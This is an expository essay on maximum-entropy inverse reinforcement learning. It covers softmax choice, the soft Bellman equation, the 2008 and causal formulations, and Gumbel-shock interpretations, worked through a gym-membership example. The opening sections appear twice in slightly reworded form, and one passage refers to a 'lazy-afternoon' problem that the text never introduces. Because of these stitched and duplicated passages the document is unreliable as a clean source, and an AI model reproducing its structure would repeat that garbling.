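# Soft-optimal future selves in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

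## What does inverse reinforcement learning assume about the person it watches?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for inferring what a person or other agent wants from a record of what it did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would account for it. Roboticists and makers of self-driving cars use IRL to train machines on human examples, and psychologists use it to describe the people and mice they study. Economists use a closely related method called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields arrived separately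 at much the same equations.

To infer what someone wants from their actions, IRL needs a behavioural model, an assumed rule for how a reward function produces behaviour. The algorithm runs this rule backwards. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, describe the standard model, in which the demonstrator (the person or agent under observation) adds up reward over all future steps and picks actions at random, strongly favouring the better ones. This is the maximum-entropy form of IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It assumes that the demonstrator plans each action as if it expected to keep choosing well, though with some randomness, at every later step.

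### A problem with two choices

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, a description of a problem in which one choice leads on to another. It consists of

- states, the situations the demonstrator can be in;
- actions, what it can do in each state;
- a transition function, the probability of each next state given the present state and action;
- a reward function R, a number for each step;
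- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, the constant factor by which reward one step later is reduced.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a small example about a gym. In the first state, a person can buy a membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for 0. Buying leads to a second state, where the person can exercise, for −16, or go home, for 0. Exercising leads to a third state, where the person has no more choices to make and enjoys the benefits, worth 30. Going home from either of the first two states ends the episode. Skalse and Abate use a kind of discounting that makes the person's preferences change over time. With a constant γ of 0.9, the preferences don't change and the arithmetic is simple.

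A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total of discounted reward. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the worth of taking action a in state s: the reward now, plus the discounted value of whatever follows. If the person will always take the best action from then on, the value V of a state is the Q of its best action, and the two definitions lock together in the Bellman equation:

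$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$$

We can solve this by working backward from the third state, which is worth 30. In the second state, exercising is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11, against 0 for going home, so the state is worth 11. In the first, buying is worth −1 + 0.9 × 11 = 8.9, against 0 for not buying. The optimal policy is to buy and then exercise.

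### The inverse problem

IRL reverses this calculation by inferring rewards from behavior. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior" when everything else about the decision process is known. Suppose a watcher sees someone buy a membership and exercise. If buying has a reward of −b, exercising −e, the enjoyment afterwards j, and going home 0, then this behavior is optimal whenever 0.9j is at least e and 0.9 × (0.9j − e) is at least b.

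The original numbers meet both conditions. So do costs of 1 and an enjoyment of 100, which describe somebody who barely minds exercise. A reward of zero for everything also meets them, because it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. Their remedy was to pick, among the rewards that fit, one that sets the observed policy as far as possible above the alternatives, but nothing in the data supports that choice over the others. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that each of the common later behavioural models also leaves a set of rewards that fit the demonstrator equally well.

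These two inequalities already rest on a behavioural model, which is that the person takes the best available action. More data cannot remove the need for such an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine both what a person wants and how they plan. For any observed policy and any reward function, some planning rule produces that policy from that reward, because a rule can output the observed policy regardless of the reward. The gym-goer may value the benefits and plan well, value nothing and exercise by reflex, or hate all of it and reliably pick the worst available action. All three explanations predict the same gym visits. The third reverses both the goals and the planning of the first, so the two also predict the same behaviour in any other environment.

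Armstrong and Mindermann found that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't reliably pick out the sensible one. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By that measure, the absurd explanations are among the simplest, and the upside-down one is about as simple as the sensible one, since it takes only two extra minus signs. This second result is less solid than the first, because program length depends on the programming language and the argument needs a "reasonable" one, but I don't think that matters much.

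## What does inverse reinforcement learning assume about the person it watches?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for working out what a person or other agent wants from a record of what it did. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and an algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would account for it. Roboticists and makers of self-driving cars use IRL to train machines on human examples, and psychologists use it to describe the people and mice they study. Economists use a closely related method called dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields arrived separately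 at much the same equations.

Inferring what people want from what they do requires an assumption about how wants lead to actions. In IRL this assumption is a behavioural model, a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour and that the algorithm runs backwards. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, describe the standard model, in which the demonstrator (the person or agent under observation) adds up reward over all future steps and picks actions at random, favouring the better ones. This is maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. In it the demonstrator plans each action as if it expected to keep choosing well, though with some randomness, at every later step.

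### A problem with two choices

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, a description of a problem in which one choice leads on to another. It consists of:

- states, the situations the demonstrator can be in;
- actions, what it can do in each state;
- a transition function, the probability of each next state given the present state and action;
- a reward function R, a number for each step;
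- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which multiplies the weight of a reward once for every step of delay.

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a small example about a gym. In the first state, a person can buy a membership, for a reward of −1, or go home, for 0. Buying leads to a second state, where the person can exercise, for −16, or go home, for 0. Exercising leads to a third state, where the person has no more choices and gets the benefits, worth 30. Going home ends the episode. Skalse and Abate discount these rewards in a way that makes the person's preferences change over time. With a constant γ of 0.9, the preferences don't change, and the arithmetic is simple.

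A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total of discounted reward. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the worth of taking action a in state s: the reward now, plus the discounted value of whatever follows. If the person will always take the best action from then on, the value V of a state is the Q of its best action, and the two definitions lock together in the Bellman equation:

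$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$$

We solve it backward, starting from the third state, which is worth 30. In the second state, exercising is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11, compared with 0 for going home, so the state is worth 11. In the first, buying is worth −1 + 0.9 × 11 = 8.9, compared with 0 for not buying. The optimal policy is therefore to buy and then exercise.

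### The inverse problem

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the reverse task of extracting the reward function from "observed, optimal behavior", with everything else about the decision process known. For example, a watcher might see someone buy a membership and then exercise, and take the reward for going home to be 0. If b is the cost of buying, e the effort of exercising and j the enjoyment afterwards, the behaviour is optimal whenever 0.9j is at least e and 0.9 × (0.9j − e) is at least b.

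The original numbers meet both conditions. Costs of 1 and an enjoyment of 100 also meet them, but describe somebody who barely minds exercise. So does a reward of zero for everything, under which every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. Their remedy was to choose, from the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by as much as possible, but the data give no reason for that choice. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that under each of the common later behavioural models, a whole set of rewards still fits the demonstrator equally well.

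The two inequalities rest on the assumption that the person takes the best available action. More data cannot remove the need for an assumption about how the person plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine both what a person wants and how they plan. For any observed policy and any reward function, some planning rule leads from the reward to the policy, because a rule can produce that policy regardless of the reward. The gym-goer may value the benefits and plan well, value nothing and exercise by reflex, or loathe exercise and its benefits but reliably pick the worst available action. All three explanations predict the same visits to the gym. The third, which reverses both the goals and the planning of the first, also predicts the same behaviour as the first in every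 other environment.

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out absurd ones, which are among the simplest when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. The upside-down explanation is about as short as the sensible one, since it needs little more than two extra minus signs. This argument is less solid than the proof before it, because program length depends on the programming language and they have to assume a "reasonable" one. Still, it is hard to avoid bringing in an assumption about planning from outside the data. Inference can then go ahead, but its results are only as good as that assumption.

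### From perfect choice to noisy choice

The oldest such assumption is that the person always chooses perfectly, and it fails on real data. Suppose the watcher records a hundred visits by a member, who exercises on 99 of them and goes home on one. With the original rewards, going home is worth 11 less than exercising, so an optimal policy gives it probability zero. The probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of its hundred choices, so it is also zero, and that one visit rules out the true reward function. The only rewards left are those under which exercising and going home tie exactly, so the watcher has to conclude that a person who exercised 99 times out of 100 is indifferent between the two.

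Rawat and Rust describe the same problem in economics as "statistical degeneracy". People in the same observed state make different choices, which a rule with one best action per state cannot explain. The usual fix is to assume that people plan optimally but act with some randomness, which *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) sums up as a policy that is "optimal (plus decision-noise)". Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, with this noise, any set of demonstrations has a nonzero probability, even if no interesting reward function would make all of it optimal.

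The noise nearly always takes the form of the softmax rule, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the demonstrator's choices depend on value. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses uniformly at random, and as β goes to infinity their choices approach perfect maximisation. If two actions differ in value by 1, the demonstrator picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5. Larger errors are rarer than smaller ones. At β = 5 the demonstrator still picks the worse action about 38% of the time when the values differ by only 0.1.

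The rule depends only on differences in value, since adding the same amount to every Q changes nothing. This also means that choice frequencies tell us something about how strongly someone prefers one thing to another. *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (2021) gives the example of a person who visits one of two bars 55% of the time. A strict maximiser with a definite preference would always visit the preferred bar, but a softmax chooser with β = 1 visits the first bar 55% of the time when it is worth about 0.2 more than the second.

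Entropy measures how spread out such a choice is. For a policy in a given state, it is H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over the actions. A certain choice has entropy 0, and an even choice between two actions has the maximum for two actions, log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The 73–27 split has an entropy of 0.58, and the 99.3–0.7 split has an entropy of 0.04. Maximum-entropy IRL is named after a statistical principle. In Gleave and Toyer's account, a modeller following this principle chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among all those consistent with the data, to assume as little as possible beyond the data.

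Choice frequencies alone don't show how strongly someone prefers an option. Someone who exercises on 90 visits out of 100 has odds of nine to one, and the logarithm of nine is 2.2. That fixes only the product of β and the difference in value, so the difference could be 2.2 with β = 1, or 11 with β = 0.2. Researchers therefore tend to set β beforehand, and a bad guess can make the results worse. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this in gridworlds, small simulated maps of squares, with demonstrators ranging from random to optimal and with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. Guessing β slightly too low was safer than guessing it too high, and with few demonstrations a low guess even worked better than using the true value. This is one algorithm in toy environments, but the result makes sense because a β that is too high brings back a mild version of the lazy-afternoon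 problem, in which a few slips outweigh a long run of good choices.

### Two uses for an inferred reward

How much these assumptions matter depends on what the reward is for. It can be used for imitation, to build a machine that behaves as well as the demonstrator, or to learn what someone wants. Ng and Russell had both uses in mind, and Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat them as the field's two main motives.

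Imitation can succeed with the wrong reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presented an algorithm that may never recover the expert's reward function but still finds a policy that performs close to the expert's under that function. Gleave and Toyer explain why. Suppose a driver's reward is a weighted sum of features of the trip, such as minutes spent and hills climbed. Two policies with the same expected discounted totals of minutes and hills then earn the same expected reward, whatever the weights are, so an imitator can match the totals without learning the weights. Google Maps provides the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of. It inferred a route preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Because the aim there is to recommend good routes, a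 wrong weight on hills does no harm as long as the routes are right.

Wrong assumptions about a person matter more when an algorithm is learning what they want than when it is predicting what they will do. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. An algorithm might correctly predict that this person will smoke tomorrow, but wrongly infer that they value smoking. An assistant that acted on that inference would keep supplying them with cigarettes.

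The gap arises because the algorithm can compensate for a mistaken model of how people plan by distorting the reward until model and reward together reproduce the behaviour. The distortion does not cause problems for an imitator that uses the same model in the same environment, but it matters when somebody takes the reward to be what the person wants or gives it to a machine that plans differently. Rawat and Rust similarly point out that two rewards that predict identical behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. The standard models are wrong about people to some degree, and Skalse and Abate cite evidence of visible differences between human data and data generated from those models.

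### What the demonstrator expects to do next

Skalse and Abate (2023) list three behavioural models behind most IRL algorithms: optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation, which is the maximum-entropy model. The last two both lead to softmax choice, but they use a different Q in the softmax rule. The gym example shows how there can be more than one candidate for Q.

In the first state, buying costs 1 whatever the demonstrator expects to do later. The rest of its worth is the continuation value, which is what the demonstrator expects to gain from the next state onward, given how it thinks it will act there. A person who is sure of exercising values the membership at 8.9. A person with the same reward function who is sure of going home values it at −1 and is better off not buying. People who expect to exercise most of the time fall in between. Evans and colleagues point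 this out about their own formula, in which the worth of an action depends on "what the agent assumes about how it will make future choices". The maximum-entropy model builds in a particular forecast through the soft Bellman equation. The watcher at the gym sees only the purchase, and must decide what the buyer expected to do next before inferring what the buyer wants.

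## How does the maximum-entropy model make the demonstrator plan around a noisy future self?

In the maximum-entropy model, the buyer of a gym membership has a definite expectation about what they will do next. That expectation comes only from solving a statistical problem, rather than from a theory of how people foresee their own behaviour. The modeller solves for the least committal policy that agrees with a record of behaviour. Gleave and Toyer work through the solution for a problem with a fixed number of steps T.

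### Matching the record

As in the driver example, the policy has to match the demonstrator's expected discounted total of each feature. The features of a step are a list of numbers φ(s, a). In the gym example, they could record whether the person bought a membership, exercised or enjoyed the benefits.

Usually, many policies pass this test. Suppose a member makes two visits, the record shows an average of one workout per two visits, and there is no discounting. Exercising with probability 0.5 on each visit matches the record, and so does always exercising on the first visit and never on the second. But a modeller who chooses the fixed pattern assumes something for which the totals give no evidence. The maximum-entropy principle favours the 50/50 policy, whose two choices have a combined entropy of 1.39, compared with 0 for the fixed one.

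For a sequence of choices, the quantity to maximise is the causal entropy:

$$H(\pi) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[H(\pi_t(\cdot \mid s_t))\big]$$

Causal entropy is the entropy of each choice given only what the demonstrator has seen by then, discounted and summed over all steps. The more familiar conditional entropy also conditions each action on later states, as if a driver choosing a road already knew which lights would turn red. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) took the idea of causal entropy from the theory of communication channels with feedback.

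Among all predictors of the demonstrator's actions, the one with maximum causal entropy provably has the smallest worst-case log-loss when the true policy could be any that matches the feature totals. This guarantee is a good reason to use the model for prediction, but it is not evidence about how people plan.

To maximise entropy under the matching condition, the modeller attaches a weight to each feature and forms the Lagrangian, which turns the condition into a term of the objective:

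$$\Lambda(\pi,\theta) = H(\pi) + \theta \cdot \left(\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\right]\right)$$

For any fixed weights θ, the totals in the demonstrator's record D are constant. Since the entropy of a choice is the expected value of −log π, the best policy maximises the expected discounted sum of θ·φ − log π. The weighted features θ·φ therefore act as a reward. Gleave and Toyer consider this reading only "(somewhat) justified", and their justification is that the resulting equations resemble those of ordinary planning.

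They leave out β, which amounts to setting it to 1. To put it back, write θ·φ as βR and divide the objective by β. The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(R(s_t,a_t) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)\right)\right]$$

which is reward plus 1/β times entropy. A policy that maximises this sum is soft-optimal.

### Solving backward from the last step

At the last step there are no later choices to think about, so Q(s, a) is just R(s, a). In each state, the modeller needs the probabilities π(a) that maximise Σ π(a)[Q(s, a) − (1/β) log π(a)] and add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(a) to zero gives

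$$Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log \pi(a) + 1\right) + \mu = 0$$

where μ is a multiplier for the condition that the probabilities add up to 1. Since μ is the same for every action, log π(a) equals βQ(s, a) plus a constant, and this is the softmax rule. The constant has to be −log Σ exp(βQ), or the probabilities would not add up to 1. It is convenient to call that quantity −βV(s), so that

$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a \exp(\beta Q(s,a)), \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(\beta(Q(s,a) - V(s))\big)$$

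V is the soft value. It first appears as a mere normalising constant, but it is also the largest amount of reward plus entropy that the state can yield. To prove this, take logs of the policy, which gives (1/β) log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and substitute:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a \mid s)\right] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,V(s) = V(s)$$

The left side is the expected Q of the softmax choice plus 1/β times its entropy:

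$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q(s,a) + \frac{1}{\beta}H(\pi(\cdot \mid s))$$

Now go back one step. An action there brings its own reward and then leads to some next state s', from which the best attainable sum of reward and entropy is V(s'). The problem is the same as before, except that Q now includes the discounted expectation of V(s'). Repeating this back to the first step gives the soft Bellman equation:

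$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a\exp(\beta Q(s,a))$$

The soft Bellman equation differs from the ordinary one only in replacing the maximum with the log of a sum of exponentials. Ziebart (2010) set out the causal theory at length in the thesis *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, and its abstract accordingly describes the algorithms as including "relaxations of the Bellman equation". Gleave and Toyer note that, for problems without a last step, applying the equation repeatedly still converges to a single solution if γ is below 1.

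The gym example shows how large the entropy term can be. With the original rewards, exercising in the second state is worth 11 and going home is worth 0. At β = 0.2, the member exercises 90% of the time. The expected Q under this policy is 9.90, and the policy's entropy is 0.32. Dividing the entropy by β gives 1.62, and adding this to the expected Q gives the state a soft value of 11.53.

Buying a membership in the first state is then worth −1 + 0.9 × 11.53 = 9.37. A planner who was sure of exercising would value it at 8.9. The buyer in the model expects to skip one workout in ten, yet still values the membership more than that planner does. The additional value comes from the entropy term, which has no counterpart in the reward function.

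### Where later choices enter the present one

The assumption about later choices sits in a single term of the equation, γ Σ P(s'|s, a)V(s'). Gleave and Toyer's derivation also gives it in unrolled form, which with β restored is

$$Q_t(s,a) = R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T-1}\gamma^{k-t}\left(R(s_k,a_k) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi_k(a_k \mid s_k)\right)\,\Big|\, s_t=s,\ a_t=a\right]$$

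The terms after R(s, a) are the demonstrator's forecast of what follows its current action. The subscript π means the expectation is taken over the demonstrator's own later policy, so the demonstrator correctly predicts how often it will choose each action. It values those later choices by its current reward function and counts the entropy of each choice as a gain.

The model includes that gain because the modeller maximised entropy over the whole sequence. An early action changes which states the demonstrator reaches later, and some states allow more spread-out choices than others. The derivative of the total entropy with respect to the probability of an early action therefore includes the entropies of the later choices. A modeller who wanted a different forecast could replace V(s') with another continuation value and keep the softmax rule for the present action.

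One effect is that a road with more branches ahead looks better. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. Having two equally good options where those routes separate adds (log 2)/β to the soft value of the shared road. The driver therefore takes the shared road twice as often as the third route, and each route has probability one third. A driver who scored each road by the best route it leads to would split evenly at the first fork and take the third route half the time.

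The same paper tested the two rules on taxi journeys in Pittsburgh. The data covered more than 100,000 miles driven by 25 drivers over 12 weeks. The researchers learned road preferences from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted routes for the other 7,403. The most likely route under the maximum-entropy model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the rule that looks only at the best route onward. The average log probability of the recorded routes was −6.85 under the maximum-entropy model and −7.91 under the other rule, so the maximum-entropy model gave a typical route almost three times the probability.

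The improvement in matching routes is small, though statistically significant, and it may have little to do with how taxi drivers expect themselves to act later in the route. The two rules spread probability over the map differently, and one could fit better for that reason alone.

### Fitting the reward

In all of this the weights θ were fixed. To find them, a fitting algorithm starts from arbitrary weights and repeats the following steps:

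1. The backward pass applies the soft Bellman equation from the last step to the first, which gives the policy for the current weights.
2. The forward pass starts from the probabilities of the initial states and pushes them through the policy and the transition function, one step at a time. This gives the expected number of visits to each state and, from these, the expected total of each feature.
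3. The update subtracts the policy's feature totals from the demonstrator's and moves each weight a little in the direction of its difference.

The loop stops when the totals match. Suppose the only feature is whether the member exercised, the only choice is in the second state, and the record shows exercise on 90% of visits. With a starting weight of 1, the policy chooses exercise 73% of the time. The difference is 0.17, so the weight rises until it reaches 2.2, where the policy also chooses exercise 90% of the time.

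This procedure is also maximum-likelihood estimation, meaning that it finds the weights under which the recorded actions are most probable. The log probability of one action is β(Q − V). Along a recorded trajectory, each Q contains the discounted V of the next state, while the following action's term subtracts that same V. If each term has the weight γ^t, everything cancels except β times the total reward on record minus the soft value of the starting state:

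$$\log\text{-likelihood} = \beta\left(\mathbb{E}_D\left[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\right] - V(s_0)\right) + \text{constant}$$

Raising a weight slightly increases the first part in proportion to the demonstrator's total for that feature, and the second part in proportion to the total the model's own policy would produce. The slope is the difference between the two totals, which is the update in step 3. The cancellation is exact only if chance events occur in the record as often as the transition function implies, so Gleave and Toyer treat it as an approximation that is reasonable for large sets of demonstrations.

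When the reward is linear in the features, the likelihood has no local maxima other than the global one, so ordinary gradient methods reach the best weights. Researchers often replace the weighted sum with a neural network. Gleave and Toyer point out that the original argument from matching features and maximising entropy doesn't apply to these networks, although the method still seems to work well in practice. The demonstrator forecasts their future self in the same way in either case, because the soft Bellman equation doesn't depend on how the modeller represents R.

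Each round of the loop requires solving the whole planning problem again. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Troussard, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2020) used a version that takes in demonstrations in small batches, but it also recomputes the soft-optimal policy before every update.

This procedure handles imperfect demonstrations better than methods that look for a single best policy. Ziebart and colleagues tested it in 2010 on a simulated helicopter. They took a controller that was optimal for hovering, added noise to its actions, and recorded five flights of 100 time steps. A method that tries to make the recorded flights optimal learned a cost function that led to poor flying, because no cost function made flights like these optimal. The cost function learned by maximum causal entropy produced a controller that did at least as well as the demonstrations on the true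 cost, and often better. The noise added to the demonstrator's actions was close to what the model assumes, so the test shows little about people whose mistakes have another source.

### Whole trajectories and good luck

The 2008 paper used a simpler formulation, without the soft Bellman equation as it stands above. It gives a probability to each whole trajectory, in proportion to the exponential of its total reward:

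$$P(\text{trajectory}) \propto \exp(\beta \times \text{total reward})$$

If every action's outcome is certain, this model is the same as the causal one. Multiplying the soft-optimal probabilities of the actions along a trajectory cancels the intermediate soft values, as in the likelihood, and leaves exp(β × total reward) divided by exp(βV), where V is the soft value of the starting state. A road map fits this case well, since a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left.

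Random outcomes are harder to fit in. Ziebart and colleagues multiplied the formula by the probability of each chance event along the way, which is an approximation. They said that it assumes chance has only a limited effect on behaviour. Taking logs of their backward pass shows what it does to the continuation value. With no discounting, the two formulations are:

$$\text{2008:}\quad Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\exp(\beta V(s'))$$

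$$\text{causal:}\quad Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Suppose an action leads to a state worth 2 or a state worth 0, with equal probability. The causal version values this action at 1. At β = 1, the 2008 version values it at log((e² + 1)/2), or 1.43. The demonstrator in that model expects good luck as well as a noisy future self. Among the trajectories that begin with this action, the formula gives those that reach the better state a combined probability of 88%, although the actual probability is 50%.

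Making the demonstrator more precise doesn't help. At β = 5 the same gamble is valued at 1.86, and as β grows, its value approaches 2, the value of the best outcome. A nearly perfect chooser would therefore treat a fair coin as almost certain to land in its favor.

Gleave and Toyer adapt an example from Ziebart's thesis in which the mistake is severe. A traveller can take a slow, certain path to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and otherwise to a state worth −100. The shortcut's expected value is −49.5, but in the 2008 model at β = 1 its value is about 0.31, because the model subtracts only log 2 from the goal's value and the bad outcome has almost no effect. In that model, a traveller who discounts the slow path to less than 0.31 would favour the shortcut.

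This error makes inference underestimate how much a person values an uncertain prize. Suppose a person is indifferent between a certain reward of 1 and a fair gamble that yields either a prize or nothing. The causal version implies that the prize is worth 2. The 2008 version at β = 1 implies only 1.49, because the optimism built into the model already explains part of the gamble's appeal.

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) traces the problem to an extra term in what the demonstrator maximises, the sum of the log probabilities of the chance events. The entropy of a whole trajectory includes uncertainty about both the demonstrator's actions and the world's responses, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable results. Causal entropy counts only the uncertainty about actions. The demonstrator still gains from its own randomness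 but not from the world's, and it again evaluates actions using the plain expectation over next states.

Gleave and Toyer describe later methods that learn from sampled trajectories, so they don't need a known transition function. One of them, guided cost learning, still builds on the older 2008 formulation, which has a sound basis only where outcomes are deterministic. Another, adversarial IRL, can start from the causal version, but many of its main results also require deterministic outcomes. "Maximum-entropy IRL" can therefore refer to two forecasts, which differ whenever chance affects outcomes.

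### The same equation with less planning

Economists derive the soft Bellman equation from random shocks to the value of each option, and they have their own methods for estimating the reward. Sanghvi, Usami and Sharma (2021) showed in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning With Explicit Policy Estimates* that several of these methods and maximum causal entropy IRL belong to one class of optimisation problems. Some recent methods use this connection to avoid re-solving the planning problem for every guess at the reward.

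*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) starts from the policy itself. A standard classifier, trained to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, estimates log π(a|s). At β = 1, this estimate is already a reward function that satisfies the soft Bellman equation. If R = log π, the exponentials of R sum to 1 over the actions in each state, so every soft value is log 1 = 0. Under this reward, the demonstrator expects a future value of 0 and still behaves exactly as observed.

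Rewards that give the same behaviour differ only by potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state. To choose among them, the modeller has to add a fact from outside the recorded behaviour, for instance that doing nothing has a reward of 0. The rest of the calculation evaluates one fixed policy, which ordinary regression can do. The soft Bellman equation still defines the answer, so the model still assumes a noisy future self, but the algorithm no longer has to plan with a new reward in every round.

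In simulations with 40 actions, the new method's mean squared error in the recovered reward stayed below 0.5. The error rose above 4 for an earlier method that learns part of its answer only from the times the demonstrator took the reference action. The new method has trouble with demonstrators who are almost deterministic, because the log of a very small probability is hard to estimate from data. If a member has skipped one workout in a thousand, one more lapse raises the estimated log probability of going home by 0.69, and the inferred reward changes with it.

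## What would have to be true of a person for this model to describe them?

In the gym example with β = 0.2, the entropy term raises the value of the state with the workout from 9.90 to 11.53. Whether the model could describe a real person depends on what that extra 1.62 stands for.

Researchers have interpreted the model's entropy term in four ways. Economists who study dynamic discrete choice treat it as reward that a gym member receives but an observer cannot see. In reinforcement learning, it is a bonus for acting unpredictably. Theories of rational inattention use nearly the same formula as a penalty for choosing carefully. In the statistical view behind Ziebart's derivation, it measures the modeller's uncertainty and does not describe the member. All four lead to the softmax rule, but they have different implications for what someone buying a membership expects and whether a skipped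 workout is a loss.

### Reasons that only the member knows

Suppose every option comes with a shock ε(a), an extra reward, positive or negative, that the member learns just before choosing and the watcher never learns. For instance, a friend might call and make going home more attractive that day. The member picks the option with the largest Q(s, a) + ε(a). McFadden (1973) used such shocks to explain single choices, and Rust (1987) extended the idea to sequences of choices.

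Both assumed that the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the high side. A shock is then at most x with probability exp(−exp(−βx)). The best total is at most x only if every option's total is, and the shocks are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

$$P\Big(\max_a\,[Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)] \le x\Big) = \prod_a \exp\left(-e^{-\beta(x-Q(s,a))}\right) = \exp\left(-e^{-\beta x}\sum_a e^{\beta Q(s,a)}\right) = \exp\left(-e^{-\beta(x-V(s))}\right)$$

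The last step rewrites the sum as exp(βV(s)), where V(s) is the soft value. The best total therefore has the same distribution as a single shock, shifted by V(s). A single shock has a mean of 0.577/β, so the expected best total is V(s) + 0.577/β. Economists often subtract that constant from every shock so that the shocks average zero, which makes the expected best total equal the soft value.

The choice probabilities come out of the same calculation. Option a wins with a total of x if its own total is x and all the others are lower. Adding up over all values of x gives

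$$\pi(a \mid s) = \int \beta e^{-\beta(x-Q(s,a))}\exp\left(-e^{-\beta(x-V(s))}\right)dx = e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-V(s))}$$

which is the softmax rule. When the member buys the membership, they don't yet know the shocks that will apply at the workout, so the continuation value is the expected best total there. That puts the soft value inside Q and produces the soft Bellman equation.

The future self in this model never makes a mistake. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, study such people, whose choices look random to an analyst but not to themselves. The member skips one workout in ten because going home is better on those days. Rawat and Rust give the average shock to an option when the person chooses it as −(1/β) log π(a|s), which is 0.53 for exercise and 11.53 for going home. Adding each to its Q gives 11.53 in both cases, so the member gets as much, on average, from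 the days they go home as from the days they work out. The membership is worth more to the member than to someone certain to exercise because it lets the member choose later, with better information.

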